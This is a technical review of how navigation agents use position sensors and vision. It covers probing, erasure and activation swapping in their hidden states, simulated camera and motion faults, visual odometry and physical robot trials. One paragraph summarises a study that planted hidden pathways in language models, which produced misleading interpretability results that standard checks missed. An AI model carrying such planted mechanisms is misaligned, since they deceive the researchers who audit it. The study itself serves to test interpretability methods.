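| Solid but invisible | Bumps into it, then may get stuck | Turns after bumping into it |

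A box used to block the agent's path should resemble objects from training, since an agent might react to a strange object without recognising it as an obstacle. Placing the same box beside the path, where it blocks nothing, controls for this. A test with one object is weak evidence of how the agent would handle glass doors or thin table legs.

An agent may follow position in one test and vision in another. *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a similar split in a conventionally designed robot. When the robot's odometry jumped, its main controller steered it towards a wall, but a safety filter that used laser measurements of the surroundings turned it away. The robot then passed safely through a doorway while still heading for the wrong place. A learned agent could likewise use position to choose its heading and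 vision to avoid obstacles, without separate components that would make the split obvious.

Cue conflicts can also occur without an experimenter creating them. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) cites research in which robot policies went on to "complete" a task according to their own joint movements, even though the images showed that it had failed.

### Removing information from the hidden state

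Experiments on the hidden state can show whether an agent uses a remembered fact. iSEE attempted this by removing individual units. The main difficulty is making sure the fact is gone from the hidden state.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two numbers in a network's state contain the same information. In a navigation agent, units 17 and 203 might both become active when a wall is on the left, and a probe trained to detect the wall might use unit 17. Removing that unit disables the probe, but a newly trained probe can use unit 203. After the removal, the agent crashes if it steers by unit 17 and steers as before if it uses unit 203. Neither result shows whether the agent needs information about the wall, because that information is still in its memory.

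Jiang tested this in small networks that tracked simple properties of sequences, such as whether the number of ones so far was odd. Removing the direction that a probe used left the information almost intact. After the first removal, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks.

A more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. On two of Jiang's tasks, removing a single direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the full set eliminated 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, though some sets reached the limit of 100 directions before probes fell to chance. Removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%. The networks depended heavily on the information, but the single-direction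 test alone would have made it seem that they barely used it.

The comparison with random removals is essential because removing many dimensions is damaging in itself. On a task that required counting nested brackets, Jiang had to remove 100 of 128 dimensions, and random removals of that size reduced performance by 31–64%. In one trained network, the method worked as intended and found no dependence. After the removal of 23 directions, a new probe performed almost at chance, but the network still solved the task.

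Other methods remove all linearly decodable information about a concept in one step. *LIBERTy* (2026) describes LEACE, which does this while changing the rest of the representation as little as possible. *LIBERTy* applies it only to concepts that can be absent, such as a symptom of a disease. Erasing an obstacle on the left has a clear meaning because the obstacle can be absent, but erasing position has no such meaning because the agent always has a position.

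Even perfect linear erasure may leave information in a nonlinear form that the network can use. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a cue can still be decoded after an intervention and whether it still affects an image classifier's decision.

An erasure can also remove too much. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions on how completely they change the target and how well they preserve everything else, then takes the harmonic mean of the two scores. An erasure that scored 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second would get 0.45 overall. Before testing whether an agent needs its memory of obstacles, experimenters should check that the erasure has not damaged its estimate of the distance to the goal.

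### Swapping hidden states between episodes

Activation swapping replaces an agent's hidden state with another instead of removing part of it. It requires two episodes with the same actions and position readings but different images. In the first, the agent sees a box on its left without touching it, and in the second, the floor there is clear. After the agent has turned away, the experimenter copies the hidden state from the first episode into the second.

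If the agent now avoids the empty floor where the box would have been, a visual memory is guiding its actions. Copying the state in the other direction should make the agent more likely to walk into the box, at least until it sees the box again. A third swap, between two episodes without a box, tests whether copying alone disturbs the agent.

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* transplanted memories into second agents that had learned to use them, so the second agents' success shows that the memories contained useful information. Swapping states within one unmodified agent instead tests whether that agent uses the information itself.

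Copying the whole state is safer than copying selected units, because combining units from different states can produce a state outside the normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with normal states that have two coordinates and lie within 1 unit of a centre. Combining the first coordinate of one state with the second of another can produce a point 1.41 units from the centre. They found that several common interventions on language models also produced unusual states. Some of the differences from normal states are harmless because they have no effect on later layers, but others activate pathways that the network does not normally use.

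Hidden pathways in a model can produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so an intervention that depended on them did not reveal the model's normal mechanism. Two common measures of how unusual an altered state was could not identify these false successes. On a pronoun task, the measures did worse than guessing, with AUCs from 0.21 to 0.46.

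Liu and Chen had more success with a test of later layers. They repeated each intervention while keeping every later unit within its normal range and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test's AUC was 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual units outside that range, but 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of activations was unusual. In unmodified models, false successes that this test can detect were rare in two families but made up about 30% of successes for one type of intervention in a third.

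Nobody knows how common this is in navigation agents. A whole state taken from a matched episode is at least one the agent can reach on its own, and an experimenter can check that the agent's later activations stay within their usual ranges.

### Matching results to conclusions

The table applies only if the comparisons are fair, meaning that position baselines cover the whole episode, probes are tested on new buildings, and random erasures are as large as the targeted ones.

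| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The hidden state adds nothing to the position history | No evidence of visual memory, though images may have supplied the same facts or may guide actions directly |
| The hidden state adds information, but no more than an untrained control | The network retains traces of its images, but there is no evidence that training improved this |
| The trained agent adds more than the control, mainly for places seen but never touched | The agent has learned to store visual information about obstacles; whether it uses this is unknown |
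| The agent fails after position ablation, but a retrained agent succeeds | The task does not require the sensor; the original agent relied on it or the replacement misled it |
| The agent and an adequately retrained agent both fail without position | The task probably requires the sensor, if only for the direction of the goal |
| The stopping place moves with the position offset, and the agent turns before reaching a visible box | The agent uses position to find the goal and vision to avoid obstacles |
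| The stopping place moves with the offset, and the agent turns only after bumping into the box | The agent relies on position for both |
| The stopping place stays near the true goal as the offset grows | The agent corrects its position with images or another accurate input |
| An erasure has no effect, but a new probe still finds the information | No conclusion about use |
| An erasure defeats new probes and harms navigation more than random erasures | The agent needs the erased directions, provided the erasure spared other information such as goal distance |
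| Swapping memories that differ only in past images changes the agent's route | Visual memory can guide the agent's actions |

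## Simulated noise in images, motion and localisation

A simulator can add faults to an agent's camera, its movements or its position reading, one at a time. Most researchers did this to learn how agents would cope with real conditions, but their results also indicate what the agents depended on. PointNav agents with an accurate position sensor coped well with unreliable movement and, if they had a depth camera, with very poor colour images. Without the sensor they nearly always failed, and they recovered only when researchers gave them another good estimate of their position.

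### Faulty images

Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained agents on clean images in 60 simulated apartments, then tested them in 15 others with seven kinds of camera fault. Spatter, for example, imitates dirt or water droplets on the lens. The PointNav agents had an exact GPS+compass throughout, and agents with a depth camera received clean depth images. For faults with several levels of severity, the table gives the success rate at the worst level.

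| Fault in colour images | PointNav, colour | PointNav, colour and depth | ObjectNav, colour | ObjectNav, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Motion blur | 95.7% | 99.4% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Low light | 94.4% | 99.5% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 95.7% | 7.2% | 24.3% |
| Defocus blur | 75.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 98.7% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
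| Field of view halved | 42.5% | 89.1% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| Spatter | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% | 21.1% |

Spatter lowered the success rate of the PointNav agent with only a colour camera by 65 percentage points, so the agent clearly did not ignore its camera. This seems to contradict the suggestion by Dwivedi and colleagues that PointNav agents rely little on images, but a misleading image is different from a missing one. A blob on the lens may look like furniture directly ahead, and training only on clean images gives an agent no incentive to learn to discount it. The blind agents described earlier reached 95% of their goals with position readings alone. They had trained for far longer, and in other buildings, but their success suggests that an agent with a ruined image could do much better than 33.6% if it had learned to disregard the camera.

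The ranking of the faults also suggests that spatter misleads the agent. The agents' image encoder had first learned to classify photographs, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured its accuracy at this task with each fault. It classified 69.8% of clean photographs correctly, 19.7% with spatter, 9.4% with defocus blur and 7.8% with speckle noise. Speckle noise reduced accuracy the most of the three, but the PointNav agent succeeded twice as often with speckle noise as with spatter. This would be unexpected if the faults harmed navigation only by removing detail. The comparison is only suggestive, because recognising an object and finding a gap between two chairs require different information.

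Spatter had no measurable effect on PointNav performance when agents had a clean depth camera. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that such agents rely much less on colour. The agents could still rely heavily on vision, because depth images are also visual input and were left intact in this comparison.

The colour-only agent reached 91.8% success after about 166,000 more training steps, with rewards, in the spattered test apartments. This was roughly 0.2% of its original 75 million steps. It may have learned to interpret images despite the blobs or to rely less on its images, but the success rate doesn't show which. Standard data augmentation, which trains the agent on randomly cropped, shifted and recoloured images, was less dependable. It raised success with the halved field of view from 42.5% to 71.7% but reduced success with spatter from 33.6% to 23.9%.

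### Stopping with a bad camera

The agents' mistakes indicate what they used each sensor for. Chattopadhyay and colleagues counted how often agents stopped outside the goal area and how often they failed to stop inside it. Faulty images made both errors much more common in ObjectNav, but neither was a major problem in PointNav.

They then ended each episode automatically as soon as the goal was in range. This raised the success rate of the colour-only ObjectNav agent by 7.1 points with clean images, and by 13.9 points with blurred images and veering movement combined. It made no significant difference in PointNav. A PointNav agent can detect its arrival from its position reading, whatever the camera shows, but an ObjectNav agent, which had no position sensor in this benchmark, has to recognise the object.

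Faulty images made PointNav agents collide more often and kept them from getting as close to the goal. This fits the theory of training, which made it plausible that agents use position and vision for different tasks.

### Unreliable movement

The same benchmark includes faults in how the agent moves. The table shows results for the PointNav agent with a colour camera.

| Fault in movement | Success rate | SPL |
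|---|---|---|
| Only the slight noise used in training | 98.8% | 83.1% |
| Constant error in step length or turning angle | 92.8% | 77.8% |
| New random error at every step | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Forward steps veer to one side by 10° | 95.7% | 76.2% |
| Noise measured on a LoCoBot, a small research robot | 96.0% | 67.8% |
| One of the two turn actions does nothing | 20.6% | 17.6% |

Most of these faults made the agent's path longer but seldom stopped it from arriving, because none of them affects the position reading. If the agent tries to turn 30° but turns 40°, GPS+compass reports the 40°, and the agent can correct its course at the next step. On a robot that estimates its position from its wheels or commands, the same fault could make the reading wrong. The high success rates therefore show that an agent with accurate feedback tolerates movement errors, but not how it would cope with inaccurate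 feedback.

When its 30° left turn failed, an agent could still reach the same heading by turning right eleven times. It usually did not find this solution, which it had never needed in training, even though its readings accurately showed that the left turns had no effect.

*Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (Datta, Maksymets and colleagues, 2020) tests what happens when movement noise also makes an agent's position estimate less accurate. One agent received its true position, and another estimated its position from depth images. Both were trained without movement noise. When the researchers added noise measured on a LoCoBot, the success rate fell from 94.8% to 84.2% for the agent with true positions and from 53.5% to 1.9% for the other. Datta and colleagues explain that an agent without the position sensor ends up away from its expected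 position and receives no information about the error.

### How small errors add up

Odometry is estimating an agent's position by adding up its movements. Visual odometry measures each movement by comparing successive images. Either way, an error in one step stays in every later estimate, and the accumulated error is called drift.

How quickly drift grows depends on the kind of error. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Some of the errors cancel, and the typical total after n steps is σ√n. If each step instead adds the same error b, nothing cancels and the total is bn. With σ = 1 cm and b = 1 mm, both totals are 10 cm after 100 steps. After 400 steps, the random error has grown to 20 cm and the constant error to 40 cm.

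Errors in heading are worse, because they turn every later movement in the wrong direction. If each step adds a random heading error with standard deviation σ_θ (in radians), the heading error grows with √n, and each forward step of length s converts it into a position error. On a straight route, the typical sideways error is about

$$s\,\sigma_\theta\sqrt{n^3/3} .$$

The next table applies these rules to forward steps of 0.25 m.

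| Error at each step | After 10 m | After 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Position, random, 1 cm | 6 cm | 9 cm |
| Position, constant, 1 cm | 40 cm | 80 cm |
| Heading, random, 0.4° | about 25 cm | about 70 cm |
| Heading, constant, 0.4° | about 1.4 m | about 5.4 m |

Errors of this size are realistic for a good simulated system. Zhao and colleagues' best ready-made replacement for the position sensor had average errors per step of about 1.1 cm sideways, 0.8 cm forwards and 0.4° in heading. In the noisy version of PointNav, the agent must stop within 0.36 m of the goal, so random heading errors alone could make it miss on a long route.

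Better odometry slows drift but does not reverse it. To remove accumulated error, an agent needs a fixed reference, such as a doorway it recognises from ten metres back.

### Training without GPS+compass

An agent could in principle learn visual odometry from images, its previous actions and the goal's coordinates at the start, but reinforcement learning is a very slow way to do this. Wijmans and colleagues' agents, which had the position sensor, reached 90% of their peak performance after 100 million steps. Zhao and colleagues report that without the sensor, the SPL was still 0 at that point. The SPL of 0.15 mentioned earlier took 2.5 billion steps to reach and is an upper bound for realistic conditions, because the training involved no noise in images or movement.

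A low SPL can hide considerable skill, however. Datta and colleagues proposed a measure called SoftSPL, which replaces success with progress towards the goal:

$$\text{SoftSPL} = \left(1 - \frac{d_T}{d_0}\right)\frac{\ell}{\max(\ell,p)} ,$$

where d₀ and d_T are the distances to the goal at the start and end, and the second fraction is the same as in SPL. An agent that starts 10 m away and stops 1 m short after an efficient walk has a SoftSPL of about 0.9 and an SPL of zero.

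Removing the sensor hurt performance much less on this measure. The table shows results with noise-free movement, after up to 60 million training steps starting from a pretrained image encoder.

| Source of position | Success rate | SPL | SoftSPL | Average final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS+compass | 94.8% | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.39 m |
| Visual odometry | 53.5% | 0.508 | 0.813 | 0.96 m |
| Adding up commanded movements | 31.1% | 0.303 | 0.797 | 1.05 m |
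| None | 9.9% | 0.096 | 0.726 | 1.57 m |

Agents without position input made most of the journey but stopped in the wrong place. They had presumably learned to track their movements roughly, which was enough to head for the right part of the building but not to stop within 0.2 m of an unmarked point.

The third row is surprising because collisions alone were enough to ruin most episodes. Every movement came out exactly as commanded unless something was in the way, so adding up commands should have gone wrong only during collisions. However, each time a wall blocks a step, the agent counts 0.25 m that it has not walked, and it cannot correct the mistake later.

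Datta and colleagues also tried to make the network learn localisation directly. During training, they had it use its hidden state to predict the goal's current position relative to the agent. This raised the SPL of the agent without position input from 0.096 to 0.179, still far below that of the agent with a separate odometry module. Training the network to predict the agent's latest movement did not help.

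### Visual odometry in place of the sensor

With a separate odometry module, one network learns to steer using true positions, and another learns to estimate movement from two successive images. The second network trains on recorded examples labelled with the correct movement by the simulator. When the agent is running, the module's estimate of each movement is used to update the goal's distance and direction, which the steering network receives in place of GPS+compass readings.

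The organisers of the Habitat challenge created a demand for such modules in 2020 by removing the position sensor and adding noise to images and movements. Steering policies that had been almost perfect became useless. Other entrants used SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a robot builds a map and uses it to work out where it is.

| System | Challenge | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
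| Organisers' baseline | 2020 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Datta and colleagues, visual odometry | 2020 | 15.7% | 11.9% |
| Winner of the 2020 challenge, map-building | 2020 | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Later system with learned SLAM | 2020 | 64.5% | 37.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, visual odometry | 2020 | 71.7% | 52.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, visual odometry | 2021 | 78% | 59% |
| Partsey and colleagues, visual odometry (described below) | 2021 | 94% | 74% |

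Zhao and colleagues trained their module on a million pairs of images, with a separate network for each action because a forward step and a turn change the image very differently. Reversing the order of the two images should reverse the estimated turn, so they penalised the networks during training when it did not.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that an agent uses different features of an image to locate itself than to avoid obstacles. In the simplest version of the module, success was 52% with colour images, 54% with depth and 61% with both. Researchers had often found colour unhelpful for steering and left it out. Zhao's team suspects that colour makes it easier to match the same point in successive images.

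A camera fault can do more damage when an agent relies on its camera to estimate its position. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the map-building agent that won the 2020 challenge, using colour and depth images. In noise-free conditions, spatter on the colour images did not reduce its success rate, which was 94.8% with spatter and 92.5% with clean images. Under the challenge's conditions, where the agent had to estimate its own movement, its success rate was 65.9% with the usual camera noise and 41.6% with spatter. The two tests used separately trained versions of the agent, and the second included other noise, so the lack of a position sensor may not account for all of the difference.

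### Localisation as the limiting factor

In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) first asked how much of the difficulty came from each kind of noise. When they kept the noise in images and movement but gave the agent its true position, it succeeded in 99.8% of validation episodes. An otherwise similar agent with a basic odometry module succeeded in 64% on the same building scans.

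They then improved the odometry module in stages and left the steering policy exactly as it was.

| Odometry module | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version, 500,000 image pairs | 64.0% | 51.9% |
| With the agent's last action as an input | 72.1% | 57.5% |
| With mirrored and reversed pairs, in training and in use | 77.0% | 61.5% |
| With 1.5 million pairs | 85.2% | 68.4% |
| With a larger network | 88.0% | 70.6% |
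| With 5 million pairs | 96.0% | 76.6% |
| True position instead of odometry | 99.8% | 79.8% |

Partsey and colleagues therefore name localisation as the limiting factor. An agent given its true position already tolerated the other kinds of noise, so removing them could have raised the success rate only slightly. Improving only the position estimates closed nearly the whole gap. An SPL of 79.8% is also close to the practical maximum. A planner with the full floor plan scored only 84.5%, because noisy movement pushes even a perfectly informed agent off the shortest path.

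Most of the improvement came at the end of the route. From the first row of the table to the second-to-last, SoftSPL rose only from 72.6% to 76.4%, while the average final distance from the goal fell from 0.58 m to 0.20 m. The agent with the basic module was already travelling in roughly the right direction but stopping too far from the goal.

The conclusion depends partly on which buildings are used for testing. All of these figures come from Gibson, the collection of scans on which both networks were trained. On another collection, Matterport3D, the agent succeeded in 94.4% of episodes with its true position and 79.4% with odometry. The odometry module's visual learning did not transfer well to these scans, where using it instead of the true position lowered success by 15 percentage points, compared with 4 on Gibson.

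The finding shows that the steering policy needs accurate coordinates from some source, and that vision can supply them if a network is trained specifically to do so. Images still matter, because they and the last action are the odometry module's only information about movement.

### What a separate odometry module cures

A module of this kind removes the need for a perfect sensor without another few billion steps of training. It also reduces the training needed to adapt the agent to a new floor or robot. When Datta and colleagues retrained only the odometry module for noisy movement, SoftSPL rose from 0.280 to 0.494 with the steering policy unchanged. The agent went in a better direction but still rarely stopped in the right place, with a success rate of only 5.8%. Partsey and colleagues warn that their module may need retraining for every robot and every new collection of buildings.

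The steering policy still depends on position. As in the earlier sensor fusion example, it still weights the position reading as if the sensor were perfect.

Further training with the imperfect estimates could in principle correct this. Zhao and colleagues trained their steering policy for another 14.7 million steps with the odometry module in place, and success rose from 81% to 82% in validation and from 69.8% to 71.7% in the challenge. Either the policy barely learned to allow for errors in the estimate, or its images contained little more about its position than the module had extracted. A test with a deliberately shifted estimate, like the cue conflicts described earlier, could help distinguish these explanations.

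Modules that compare only two successive images also cannot recognise a place they have visited before and use it to correct the drift built up since then. Datta and colleagues tested a conventional system that could do this because it used ORB-SLAM2, which matches visual landmarks against a map it has built. With noisy movement, this system succeeded in 70.0% of episodes, almost as often as without noise (70.8%), while the best learned agent without true positions succeeded in 6.0%. However, the conventional system's routes were very inefficient, with an SPL of 0.267.

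Datta and colleagues attribute this result to the system's path-planning rules, which include a random action one time in ten to free it when it gets stuck, and not to the quality of its localisation. The rules explain the long routes, but stopping within 0.2 m of an unmarked point in 70% of episodes is hard without a good position estimate, so the landmarks probably helped too.

Visual odometry also makes probe results harder to interpret. Suppose a probe decodes information about reachability from the memory of an agent with an odometry module. That information may have come from the sequence of goal distances, as in the original PointNav agents, but those distances now come from images. Crediting vision without qualification would be misleading, since the steering network may still have learned nothing about what a wall looks like.

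### Noisy localisation in 2025 and 2026

*Autonomous Embodied Agents*, a 2025 thesis, still describes noise-free PointNav as saturated and the noisy version as problematic. Partsey and colleagues' 94% result suggests that noise is less of a problem in simulated buildings like those used in training. More recent systems address longer routes, other robots and different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable with the challenge results.

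Some systems still use the original kind of policy. *Memory Over Maps* (2026) describes a system that finds objects using stored images, then navigates to them with a pretrained PointNav policy that receives depth images and the goal's distance and direction. When the policy outputs a stop action, the system checks whether the object is visible to the depth camera. If it confirms less than 5% of the object's points in view, it replaces the stop with a forward step. This check requires the goal to be an object, so it would not work for bare coordinates in the middle of a floor.

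*DevGRU* (2026) notes that accumulated odometry errors can make point-goal methods fail on long indoor routes, and that adding accurate global localisation would defeat the purpose of navigating without a map. It divides the route into intermediate goals and has the network predict corrected coordinates for them, so that less error carries over from one stretch to the next.

*OctoNav* gives the start and goal in the building's own coordinates, on the grounds that errors accumulate more easily in relative coordinates when a route has many turns. Fixed coordinates may be easier to learn from, but they cannot prevent drift by themselves, because the model still has to work out from its images how far it has moved and turned.

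*LoGoPlanner* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) builds localisation into the navigation network. Many earlier networks of this type depend on an external localisation system because they process only a single image or a short clip, which is too little to track position over a long route. LoGoPlanner processes a long history of colour and depth images. During training, it predicts the camera's position, the robot's position and the shape of the surroundings. The planner uses the internal features behind these predictions instead of the predicted coordinates, so that a wrong coordinate does not pass directly into the plan. To make the network less dependent on one robot, the researchers varied the camera's height between 0.25 m and 1.25 m and tilted it by up to 30° in the training data.

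In simulation, LoGoPlanner achieved a relative improvement of 27.3% over baselines that received perfect localisation. Peng and colleagues present this as evidence that LoGoPlanner's own position estimates are effective. The estimates must be good enough for the task, but better localisation cannot explain the improvement, because the baselines' localisation was already perfect. The improvement more likely comes from the rest of the design, such as the network's memory of the surroundings.

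Researchers can also train on imperfect readings from the start. The policies in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) learn from 4,565 hours of driving by remotely controlled robots in 35 countries. At each step they receive a colour image and a noisy distance and direction to the goal, calculated from positions that the researchers estimated by combining GPS, magnetometer and wheel-speed data. A policy trained this way at least has a chance to learn that the reading can be wrong.

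*Visual-Wi-Fi Navigation to Signal-Emitting Devices* (2026) shows how inaccurate readings affect a policy trained on accurate ones. Its agents look for a device by its Wi-Fi signal, so the uncertainty is in the goal's location rather than the agent's. A PointNav policy receives only a distance and a direction, which don't distinguish the two kinds of error. When the researchers replaced the true goal with a running estimate from the signal, the PointNav policy succeeded in 49.8% of episodes. It succeeded in 17.8% when the agent instead explored at random for up to 100 steps and then kept its estimate fixed.

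The paper's own policy did little better at first, with 53.0%. After further training on Wi-Fi readings it reached 68.6%, and the average error in the final estimate of the device's position fell from 2.56 m to 1.24 m. Zhao and colleagues gained much less from further training with visual odometry. One likely reason is that a Wi-Fi agent can improve its estimate by choosing where to walk, since each new position provides another measurement of the same fixed source. An odometry module that only compares successive images has no fixed reference point, so its error grows with each step.

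## Experiments on physical robots

A simulator can report an agent's exact position, but a robot in a building has to estimate it. Experiments on physical robots show how well policies trained on exact positions work with estimates. The successful robots described below mostly had accurate laser localisation. They also appear to have used their cameras to get around obstacles.

### Where a robot's position reading comes from

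In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of localising a LoCoBot, checking the results of 45 tests with a measuring tape. Estimates from the wheels and motion sensors were wrong by about 40 cm on average, and estimates from a laser scanner, which they chose to use, by about 7 cm. The robot had to stop within 20 cm of its goal, so with the wheel and motion-sensor estimates it would often have missed even if it had steered perfectly.

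A laser system estimates position by comparing measured distances to nearby surfaces with a map, so its errors don't keep accumulating. The policy receives this estimate in the same form as GPS+compass readings, but another program produces it by sensing the building. A robot whose policy didn't use the camera would therefore still depend on a sensor that detects walls.

Peng and colleagues point out that position is harder to estimate on legged robots because each step shakes the cameras and motion sensors. Many systems also require exact measurements of how the camera is mounted on the robot. If the camera points 1° further left than the software's settings specify, visual odometry will misplace the end of a straight 10 m walk by about 17 cm. Peng and colleagues' planner learns to allow for different camera heights and downward tilts, but it assumes the camera has no sideways rotation.

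An inaccurate position estimate can also distort the score. Suppose the estimate is half a metre too far east and is used both to guide the robot and to judge whether it has arrived. A policy that relies entirely on the estimate will stop half a metre from the goal and still be scored as successful. Kadian and colleagues also scored their robot by its laser position, but their tape measurements indicate how large such errors were likely to be.

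### Sensor use in a castle and an office

In *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021) tested PointNav policies on a LoCoBot in a furnished nineteenth-century castle and a modern office. The robot had to cope with mirrors, glass, slippery floors and thick carpets. The policies were trained entirely in simulation. At each step they received colour and depth images, the previous action, and a noisy distance and direction to the goal.

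The localisation software, which supplied the robot's position, had a map of each building exported from the simulator. It therefore had prior information about a building even if that building was new to the policy.

The researchers compared three policies. They trained one on 72 other buildings, one on a scan of the test building with part left out, and one on the other buildings and then on the scan. The table gives success rates over 11 routes in the castle and 10 in the office.

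| Training | Castle, simulated | Castle, real | Office, simulated | Office, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other buildings only | 73% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Test building only | 100% | 73% | 70% | 80% |
| Other buildings, then test building | 100% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The third regime gave the most reliable results, with a real-world SPL of 79.7% in the castle and 92.2% in the office. A conventional planner with a full map of the office had an SPL of 92.8%.

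Most other differences in the table are too small to interpret. For example, the policy trained on other buildings failed on three simulated castle routes and no real ones, but if simulation and reality were equally difficult, all three failures would still occur in simulation about 11% of the time. The same policy failed five times in the real office and never in the simulated one. This difference is harder to attribute to chance, since it would occur about 2% of the time under the same assumption.

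Success also depended heavily on the route. In the real office, this policy succeeded on one of five routes in one group and four of five in the other, although the whole building was new to it.

### Importance maps

Sadek and colleagues used Grad-CAM to estimate which inputs influenced each decision. It calculates gradients, which measure how much the network's output for the chosen action would change if the features in the last convolutional layer changed slightly. Projecting these gradients onto the image maps the regions that matter most, and adding them together measures the importance of vision at that moment.

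The importance of the position signal stayed roughly flat throughout an episode, while the importance of vision rose and fell. When boxes blocked the way to the goal, visual importance peaked as the robot turned to avoid them. It was much lower when the same boxes were out of the robot's way, apart from one moment when the robot might have been checking whether they blocked its path. So the boxes' appearance alone cannot explain the peak.

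On an L-shaped route, the policy made little use of depth images along the first straight stretch but relied on them much more when it had to find the turn. It made almost no use of them at the goal, where the distance reading was enough to decide when to stop. This fits the split between vision and position sensing that the theory of training made plausible.

Gradients do not establish causation, however. They measure the effect of a small change in an input, which can differ greatly from the input's total contribution. Suppose a network's probability of turning depends on a visual signal v, from 0 for a clear path to 1 for a blocked one:

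$$P(\text{turn}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(v-0.5)}} .$$

As v rises from 0 to 1, the probability rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, so vision determines the decision almost completely. Yet its gradient is 2.5 at v = 0.5 and only 0.07 at v = 1. A peak in importance may therefore mark a close decision rather than the strongest use of vision. In the box episode, visual importance peaked when the robot turned left and then immediately right, so the decision may have been close at that point.

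A flat curve is just as ambiguous, because the position signal could have guided the robot throughout without producing a peak. For example, if a network's score for turning left is always twice the angle to the goal, the gradient is 2 at every step, whether the robot needs to turn sharply or not at all.

The robot might also have detected the boxes because its position stopped changing. Sadek and colleagues report that visual importance peaked when the boxes fully blocked the robot, so the timing does not rule this out. The matched runs described earlier, with and without a box, would be stronger evidence than the maps.

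### Training with realistic motion

Janny and colleagues tested their policies in 262 episodes on a real robot. The robot received camera images, range readings and two estimates of its position and velocity, one from wheel odometry and the other from laser localisation. It received the goal's coordinates only relative to its starting point, so the network had to work out the goal's current direction. During training, an extra output learned to predict the goal's current direction and distance from the network's hidden state, with the simulator providing the correct values.

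The best policy, trained in a simulator that reproduced how the real robot speeds up, slows down and overshoots, succeeded in 92.5% of real trials. Two simpler versions trained without this motion model, one using fixed steps and turns and the other using speed commands that took effect instantly in simulation, succeeded in 10% and 0%.

The success radius was 1 m on the real robot and 0.2 m in simulation, so the 92.5% success rate does not imply centimetre accuracy. The simpler versions had learned to expect the wrong response to their commands. Poor localisation alone is unlikely to explain their failures, because they had the same kinds of sensors.

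The researchers randomly altered the colour images during training. When they also did so while the robot was running, real-world success rose by about 15%. Only the colour images changed, so the policy must have been sensitive to them. However, the unaltered images may have been misleading it, as with the spattered lens in simulation.

### Sensitivity to motion and odometry

Janny and colleagues then tested which changes harmed a policy most. In simulation, they altered the robot's response time, maximum speed or damping, which controls how far it overshoots. Separately, they added noise to the odometry readings.

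These changes have different units, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. The researchers used 1,000 recorded sequences of actions, each lasting five seconds, and measured how far the robot's path under the changed conditions was from its path under the training conditions. They called this the distance to belief and plotted success for distances from 0 to 2 m.

Odometry noise harmed both tested policies the most. The policy trained with realistic motion tolerated changed dynamics better than the one trained with instant speed changes, but the paper is not entirely consistent about how well. It describes this policy as robust to changed dynamics in one place, but says in another that response time and damping had large effects, almost comparable to that of odometry. It is therefore clearer which policy did better than how large the difference was.

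The sensitivity to odometry does not show that the policy did not use its camera. In these simulated tests it had to stop within 0.2 m of an unmarked point, so an odometry error of half a metre could cause a failure however well the policy detected the furniture. It would be useful to record collisions separately from stops in the wrong place. If noisy odometry mainly increased stops in the wrong place, the policy would be relying on position to reach the goal and on other sensors to avoid obstacles.

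The researchers also trained a policy on randomly varied dynamics and gave it a description of the current settings. Under the widest variation, this raised success by 31% for response time, 28% for damping and 11% for maximum speed. The policy could evidently adapt when given these settings, but a real robot would first have to estimate them from its sensors.

### Prediction and correction

To explain how the policy combines these sources, Janny and colleagues propose a learned version of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position. The filter first predicts where the robot should be after a command, then corrects the prediction with a sensor reading. Along one line, the calculation is

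$$\hat{x}^- = \hat{x} + u, \qquad P^- = P + Q,$$

$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}^- + K(z-\hat{x}^-),$$

where x̂ is the old position estimate, u the expected movement and z the sensor reading. P, Q and R are the expected squared errors of the old estimate, the movement and the sensor.

Suppose the old estimate has a typical error of 3 cm and the movement adds an error of 4 cm. The predicted position then has a typical error of 5 cm, since 3² + 4² = 5². If the sensor's error is also 5 cm, K is 0.5, and a reading 10 cm beyond the prediction moves the estimate by 5 cm. If the sensor's error is 20 cm, K falls to about 0.06 and the same reading moves the estimate by only 0.6 cm.

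A neural network would have to learn both steps from experience. To test for the first, Janny and colleagues trained probes to predict the robot's future position from the network's hidden state, up to 20 steps or about six seconds ahead. On about 39,000 simulated trajectories in new buildings, a linear probe had an average error of 0.77 m. The robot could travel 6 m in six seconds at its top speed of 1 m/s, so the hidden state evidently contains useful information about where the robot is going.

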